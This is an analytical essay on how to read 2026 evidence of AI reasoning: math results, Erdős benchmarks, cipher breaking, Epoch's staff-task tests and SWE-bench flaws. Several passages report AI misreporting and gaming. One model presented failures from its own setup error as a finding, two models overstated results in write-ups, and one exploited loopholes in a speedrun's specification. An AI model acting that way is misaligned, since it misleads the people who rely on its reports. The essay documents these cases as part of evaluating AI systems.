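The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. For instance, the map (*x*, *y*) → (*x* + *y*², *y*) has the inverse (*x*, *y*) → (*x* − *y*², *y*). A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point, and in this example it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture is that every such map whose determinant is a non-zero constant has a polynomial inverse.

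In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture (Monash Lens, *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*). The counterexample is a map in three variables. Checking it involves calculating nine derivatives, confirming that the determinant is constant, and showing that the map has no inverse, for example by finding two inputs with the same output. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz independently verified it almost immediately with the proof checker Isabelle (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

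In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao notes that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. For example, a polynomial in three variables of degree 5 or less has 56 coefficients, and a map needs three polynomials, so there are 168 coefficients to choose. Even if each could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^80 maps to try. A person or a machine must therefore have narrowed the search a great deal before the check.

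Recall of the counterexample is also very unlikely. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes an exchange a few days after the announcement, in which the blogger asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture. Claude objected to the question because, as far as it knew, nobody had found a counterexample.

It is less clear how to divide the credit between the model and the people. Ramos and colleagues report that the announcement credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude with work leading to the map.

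### Successes without a denominator

An announced solution shows that a system can solve at least one hard problem, but not how often it can do so. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom cite a 2026 lecture in which Tao observed that "successes are announced and failures are not". Tao also pointed out that outsiders often don't know how many attempts a company made, how much it spent, how much people guided the model or how much of the solution was already in the literature.

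Costs can mislead in the same way. When OpenAI announced ten results in August, its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the price of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. This figure covers ten problems that the model solved, so we can't infer from it what an average attempt at a hard problem achieves for the money.

For OpenAI's next release, we know how many problems the model was given. On 6 October, the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made at least some progress on about 9% of them. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI mostly used a single prompt.

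The 9% figure is far more informative than a list of successes, but it doesn't mean the model has a 9% chance of solving an open problem, because progress can fall well short of a solution. The figure also depends on which problems were selected. Adding a thousand easy problems to the 4,000 would raise it even if the model stayed the same.

Less than a day after releasing the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the papers came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. People have to check the other papers. Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026).

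### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

The research group Epoch AI worked with Bloom on a test that fixes the total number of problems in advance. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that Bloom picked 68 of the 652 Erdős problems still unsolved in August 2026, based on which he considered both significant and difficult. A person who solved one could expect to publish the solution in a leading journal.

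Each model gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can use calculation tools and an offline collection of mathematics papers. It has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, and a separate program checks that the proof is valid and that the model hasn't changed the statement.

GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none. Astra also solved a third problem in this run, but Epoch AI didn't count that solution, which cost $405, because it had underestimated Astra's prices and so allowed the model to spend more than intended.

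Epoch AI then let Astra try again, often with more money and different setups. Across all attempts, it solved five problems:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

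The cheapest successful attempts at these problems, counting one per problem, cost $1,586 in total. All the attempts cost more than $220,000, about 140 times as much. Most of the money went on failures, including 172 attempts at 56 other problems. A company that reported only its successful attempts could make the same work look much cheaper than it was.

Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Astra solved both, problems 74 and 126, every time and always for less than $300, so the difference on those two problems is almost certainly real. The result is much less informative about other hard problems. Even if the 68 problems were a random sample, solving two would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%, and they aren't random, because Bloom chose them by taste.

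Problem 1 is probably the oldest open Erdős problem, dating from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. Both {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} work, but the second has a smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured that the largest of *n* such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. The best previous construction had a maximum of about 0.22 × 2^*n*. Astra showed that the fraction can be as small as one likes if *n* is large enough.

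Adamczewski and Bloom think that Astra's four proofs for problem 126 contain three distinct arguments, which give results of different strength. This would be odd if the model had been reproducing a single memorized proof. The test was also well protected against leaks, since nobody knew a solution to any of the 68 problems in August 2026. Later models may have been trained on the new solutions, so Epoch AI plans to leave out problems solved before a model's training ended.

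The requirement to use Lean probably makes the score too low, because a model could find a valid argument and then run out of money translating it into Lean. OpenAI's proof of the unit distance result was 18 pages long, but a later Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that wasn't yet in Lean's library and had to be proved too.

Other test designs avoid this drawback but have others. HorizonMath and Epoch AI's earlier set, FrontierMath: Open Problems, require an object that a program can check, such as a particular graph. Most open problems require a general proof instead. The required object also may not exist, and Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems in its earlier set have no solution of the required kind. First Proof uses problems that mathematicians have already solved, with solutions of at most 12 pages, and experts grade the answers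 by hand. Astra got 7 of 10 right in October for $36. Scores of 70% on one set of research problems and 3% on another show how much results depend on the choice of problems and the form of the answer.

Even when problems are stated formally, people can disagree about how many a system has solved. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-finding system on 353 Lean statements about Erdős problems, and it resolved nine. Some of those nine were only parts or variants of a problem, and Adamczewski and Bloom count just four problems that the system unambiguously solved.

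### A proof nobody has read

In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how far the number of primes up to any point can differ from a standard estimate. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Because the proof was joint work, it doesn't show what the model can do alone.

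The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day, using several proof checkers, that every step is valid. But there is no version that people can follow. Alpöge's attempt to produce one came to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). This makes it very hard to work out which ideas were new, as nine mathematicians did for the unit distance proof.

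### Ciphers

Deciphering an old message is another problem without a recorded answer, but a solution can be checked by whether it produces readable text. In autumn 2026, people used language models to solve many historical ciphers. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter written in code on Napoleon's orders. Astra took six hours, working from a single prompt and one image of 24 rows of invented symbols (Tyson, 2026, *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 217-year-old Napoleonic code in just six hours*).

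A readable answer is stronger evidence that the key is right when the message is longer. Suppose each symbol stands for one letter. Five different symbols could spell "house", "print" or any other five-letter word without a repeated letter, so a readable answer doesn't show that the key is right. In a message of several hundred symbols, symbols recur and must stand for the same letter each time, so a wrong key almost always produces nonsense. If the solver may also assume spelling mistakes, abbreviations and meaningless symbols, more wrong keys can produce readable text, and the solver needs a longer message to be sure.

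The solver can run this check any number of times, so success may involve a lot of search. Schneier (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message*, quotes an account of Astra doing this with a German Enigma message. Carter Leffer had asked it only to try to break any of the unsolved messages on a website. Astra chose the most promising one and suspected that it was connected to another message. After trying many other approaches, it guessed that the text contained the place name "Rosenow" twice in a row. It then wrote a simulator of the machine and a program that searched for a key consistent with this guess, and found the full text.

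A typical army Enigma had about 10^20 settings, too many to try one by one. A correct guess at part of the text cuts the search to roughly a million rotor settings, because the guess reveals how the operator had wired the plugs. Astra didn't invent this method, which codebreakers used in the Second World War. But Astra chose the message and the guess that made the search feasible, and it couldn't have found either in a list of answers.

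Some of the other ciphers may have needed less search than they seem to. *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher* (prinz, 2026) describes the solution of a cipher that first replaces each letter with a pair of letters from A, D, F, G, V and X. A list of known keys for this system is available online, and trying those is much easier than searching all possible keys.

Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people using AI had cracked most of them since mid-September. This is a high success rate on a list that existed beforehand, but nobody recorded how many attempts each cipher took, so the success rate per attempt can't be calculated here either.

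### Recombination and understanding

The remaining disagreement is about whether combining known techniques counts as general reasoning. Tao describes a spectrum. At one end, a model reproduces a solution from the literature. Further along, it combines known results in ways that can amount to real research. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that solutions are often hard to place on this spectrum, because a small, overlooked change to an existing method can solve even a famous problem.

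A sceptic could argue that a model with access to most of the published literature can draw on a huge number of techniques and keep trying them for as long as it is run. On this view, the new results show that mathematicians had left many combinations of techniques untested, especially where they believed a conjecture and so saw little reason to look for a counterexample. The unit distance and Jacobian results fit this description well.

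But the number of possible combinations also weakens the sceptic's argument. A list of 1,000 techniques contains about 500,000 pairs and 40 billion sets of four, and trying just one set can take pages of work. A system that finds a useful combination for a few hundred dollars must be good at judging which techniques belong together. Mathematicians rely on the same skill, and much of their best work also combines existing ideas. When GPT-5.4 Pro solved another Erdős problem in about 80 minutes, Tao thought the solution revealed a connection between two areas of mathematics that nobody had described before, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*.

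Not all the results come from long, tedious constructions. Problem 548, from 1962, is about how many connections a network needs before it must contain every branching pattern of a given size. Astra's proof, which Bloom calls "surprisingly short and elegant", works by counting the same collection of arrangements in two ways and comparing the totals.

Recombination therefore seems a poor reason to deny that these models reason in mathematics. They reached sound conclusions on unfamiliar problems through long chains of steps, many of which a computer has checked. That is most of what general reasoning requires, but the evidence comes from one subject in which proofs are unusually easy to verify. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls such results an existence proof. The 68-problem test suggests that success on the hardest problems is still uncommon.

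In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they think companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They argue that solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

Their objection is about what mathematics is for, so it doesn't settle whether the models reason, but it affects what we can infer from a solution. A person who proves a famous conjecture can nearly always explain the proof, adapt it to related questions and suggest what to study next. The Riemann proof shows that a valid proof can now exist without an explanation that anyone can follow.

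Tests built on open problems also don't test whether a system can choose what to prove. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge this about their own test and quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover the right intermediate statements than to prove them. In the 68-problem test, Erdős and the mathematicians whose questions he popularized had already chosen the problems.

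## Whether high scores carry over to professional work

In November 2026, Epoch AI reported how well six leading models did tasks from its own staff's work. No model met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 nearly tie at the top of Epoch's combined index of benchmark results, but Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable on the staff tasks. Newer models tend to do better on both benchmarks and paid work, so benchmark scores are somewhat informative. But they are a poor guide to whether a model can finish a job that has no set answer, and general reasoning should include the ability to do such jobs.

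### Tasks from Epoch AI's own work

Epoch chose tasks that its employees do regularly. The first round, in October, had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

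People then graded the output by hand against a rubric, a list of the things an employee's work would have to get right. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that only a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gives the November results with newer models. These are the leaders' average scores in the two rounds, next to their scores on the index:

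| Round | Model | Epoch's index | Rubric items met |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 65% |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 65% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 82% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | about 174 | 65% |

OpenAI's model gained about five points on the index but did not improve on the work, while Anthropic's model improved on both. This comparison is rough because Epoch can change the tasks between rounds.

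A model can average 82% and still fail every task, because one serious fault is enough to make an employee redo the work. Suppose a rubric has 20 items and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one. It would meet all 20 in only 2% of attempts. At 98% per item, it would meet all 20 in 67% of attempts. So the number of tasks a model can take over may stay at zero for a long time and then rise quickly.

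"None on any task" covers only the tasks that Epoch has kept in its test, which also helps keep that number at zero. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch removed that task and now partly automates it. Two Claude models also reached contractor level, but not employee level, at analysing a data centre.

The models did best at coding and data analysis. On research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the most important findings. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a simple one.

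Astra's mistake is a failure of reasoning, whereas a cluttered chart may only show poor taste. A researcher who sees a fifth of the runs return empty results should first suspect a fault in the set-up.

The models also preferred their own output to better human work. This helps explain why success in mathematics doesn't carry over easily. No proof checker exists for research plans, so the model has to identify the best plan itself.

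### Research with and without a clear target

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently discovered and that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. For example, if the human method had reduced an error rate from 30% to 20%, Sol's would have reduced it to 28.5% and Fable's to 29.8%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

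Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weak evidence that they can invent such a method themselves. Any test based on a recent discovery has this problem once models have been exposed to the discovery.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoided it by using unpublished work. They gave the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks on their own. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second model with a different harness failed in the same ways. MINT Research's *Evaluations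 and Measurement* (2026) adds that the study's coauthors recorded their predictions before the runs.

Two papers are a small sample, and people who have spent months on one approach may judge another too harshly. We would also need to give the same questions and the same six days to human researchers who are new to them to tell how much of the failure comes from the difficulty of the questions.

Models do much better when a research task has a clear target. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on a single graphics processor. Claude Fable 5 beat the record by 7.6%, though it exploited loopholes in the task's specification. The AI company Prime Intellect ran agents on another research task with steady feedback and no internet access. The models differed widely in which experiments they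 chose and how they interpreted noisy results. Some found improvements, but the techniques that worked all resembled known methods.

In these contests, someone else had decided what to improve and how to measure it. Kirgis and colleagues left more of these decisions to the agents, which had to work out what evidence would answer the question.

### Software tests and maintainers

Software engineering falls between these extremes, because a program can test part of the work. SWE-bench Verified, long the standard benchmark, consists of 500 issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the issue and the code as it was before the fix. After the model changes the code, the scoring program runs two sets of tests that the model can't see. One set fails on the old code and should now pass, and the other checks that existing features still work.

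OpenAI released this set in 2024 after experts had reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier version, with three people examining each. By February 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated why. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%:

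- In 35.5%, the tests insist on details that a correct fix doesn't need. One problem asks for a diagram tool to read type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions, so a working fix with another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests check for features that the description leaves out. One describes a single missing root in a mathematical function, but its tests also cover two other issues that the original programmer fixed at the same time.
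- The remaining 5.1% have other faults.

OpenAI chose problems that o3 found hard, so we can't assume that 59.4% of the whole benchmark is faulty. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or 16.4% of all 500. A model that solved every sound problem and none of those 82 would score at most 83.6%, and the best models were already within three points of that in February. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had estimated that 5–10% of the problems were faulty, and Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

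A model can pass a faulty test if it has memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't specify. The model's reasoning text included the parameter and a rough guess at which software version had introduced it.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the benchmark, with 15 turns for each task. GPT-5.2 wrote the code change for one task after seeing a short piece of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a fix from the task's number alone. GPT-5 had access to the original fixes, so another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much.

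Epoch runs the benchmark offline and deletes each project's later history so that a model can't look up the fix during the test, but the model could still recall a fix it saw in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder leaks.

The second version of FrontierCode, a benchmark launched by the coding company Cognition in October 2026, grades a change by whether the project's maintainer would merge it, meaning accept it into the code. A maintainer wouldn't reject a good fix just because a function has an unexpected name, but might reject a fix that passes every test if it is hard to read, duplicates existing code or treats the symptom and leaves the cause. The score therefore also measures judgement about what a project needs.

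In Anthropic's comparison in November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest on this version, at 49.1%. We can't attribute the whole gap between this and the 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified to the stricter standard, because the tasks also differ. Maintainers can also disagree about what they would merge, so we need to check how often two of them reach the same verdict.

Testing systems on private code is another way to prevent recall. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks, such as correcting bills and calculating taxes, on code licensed from companies. The best of eight systems, Fable 5.1 with Anthropic's coding harness, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. The test had 640 attempts in total, but with only ten tasks the standard error could be as high as 15 points. The result suggests such work is still hard for the best models, but it is too imprecise to rank them.

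### One factor behind many scores

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which is the statistical argument for a general ability. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman similarly found that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the rest, and he proposed that a general intelligence contributed to their performance in all of them.

Suppose ten benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.7 across a large group of models. Factor analysis is a way to find the single number per model that accounts for the most variation in the scores. If the scores are on a common scale, this number accounts for (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the variation, where *k* is the number of benchmarks and *r* is the correlation between each pair. Here that is (1 + 9 × 0.7)/10, or 73%, so one number per model could replace the ten scores with a fairly small loss of information.

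The Epoch Capabilities Index also gives each model a single number. It assigns each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, then chooses the values that best fit this curve:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 150 should score 27%, one at 160 should score 50% and one at 170 should score 73%. The curve lets Epoch compare models tested on different benchmarks and keep using the same scale after an old benchmark becomes saturated. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Fable 5.2's record of 174 was above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

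A single number can summarise many scores even if they don't reflect a single ability. Suppose that 70% of the variation on each of the ten benchmarks comes from how much training a model had, and the other 30% from practice on that kind of task. Every pair of benchmarks would then correlate at 0.7, and one factor would account for 73% of the variation. But the models might have learned ten separate skills that improved together because richer companies paid for more training in all of them. Shared answer formats can also make rankings similar, as Desai and colleagues found. The factor may measure the size of a training budget as much as it measures reasoning, which is a problem of construct validity.

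This also helps explain how two models can tie on the index and differ by 17 points on professional work. Models several generations apart differ greatly in their overall training, which moves most scores in the same direction. Two leading models released in the same month differ much less in overall training, so what each company chose to train for matters more.

The index can hide such differences even between benchmarks. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee calculated separate versions of the index for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed 164 to 167 in software engineering. By late October, the two models' overall scores were 169 and 166, probably because Epoch had added new results. The scale therefore shifts slightly depending on which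 benchmarks it includes.

Tests of professional work also rank models differently. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, although they considered it bad at software engineering. Fable 5.2 came out well ahead on Epoch's tasks. Finding out which model is better at a particular job therefore requires a test of that job.

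An experiment would be more informative than further correlations. If researchers trained a model only on maths and its legal analysis improved too, that would suggest the two draw on a common ability. The correlation between maths and law scores can't show this as long as developers train their models on both.

### Rapid improvement and missing context

Poor results on professional work may soon be out of date. The Remote Labor Index tests models on real freelance projects such as architectural drawings, animations and web applications. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent matched or beat the professional on only 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out. Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%. The newer models also had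 better harnesses, so the models account for only part of the gain.

Even a very high score on such a benchmark would not fully settle whether an AI system can do professional work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews this test and two others, including GDPval. OpenAI based GDPval's tasks on the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who had 14 years of experience on average (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). Brand and Burnham expect progress on all three tests to go along with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, while an employee often has to find out what the task is, whom to ask and when to stop.

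AI companies describe much more progress in their own work. OpenAI says its researchers use Sol at every stage of development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Anthropic says people now make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction in the work Claude handles. This may be compatible with the results of Kirgis and colleagues, because a percentage of decisions doesn't show how important each one was. A company can give a model thousands of small decisions with measurable outcomes while people make the few that determine whether a project is worth doing. The companies also profit from the impression that their models can do research.

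Ethan Mollick, who had early access to Fable 5.2, considers it "almost" an artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He still finds areas where the model is much worse than people, but he says the gaps no longer come from simple errors and have become harder to describe. This agrees with Epoch's examples, in which models did much of a task well and then misjudged what mattered.

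Another reply is that the models lacked context or tools. This is worth taking seriously, because changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. It is less convincing as an explanation of the failures Kirgis and colleagues found, since the agents had days of computing time and the failures recurred with another model and harness. Epoch gave its models the background a new employee would get, but new employees can also ask questions, show a draft to a colleague and learn from the comments.

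Learning on the job is a separate skill from doing well at the first attempt. Epoch AI found in July that models didn't improve with practice at *Earthborne Rangers*, a complex board game. It has since reported that leading models, starting with GPT-6 Astra, play better on average than the median person. The test gives a model eight practice games and then counts the better of two scored games, so a high score could come from learning or from playing well from the start.

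Epoch could test whether missing context explains the result by giving a model one round of comments on each draft, as a manager would, and grading the revised version. If Fable 5.2 then met the standard on most tasks, the original result would mainly reflect the ban on human help. If it fixed only the faults mentioned in the comments and left similar ones, the problem would more likely be its own judgement of the work.
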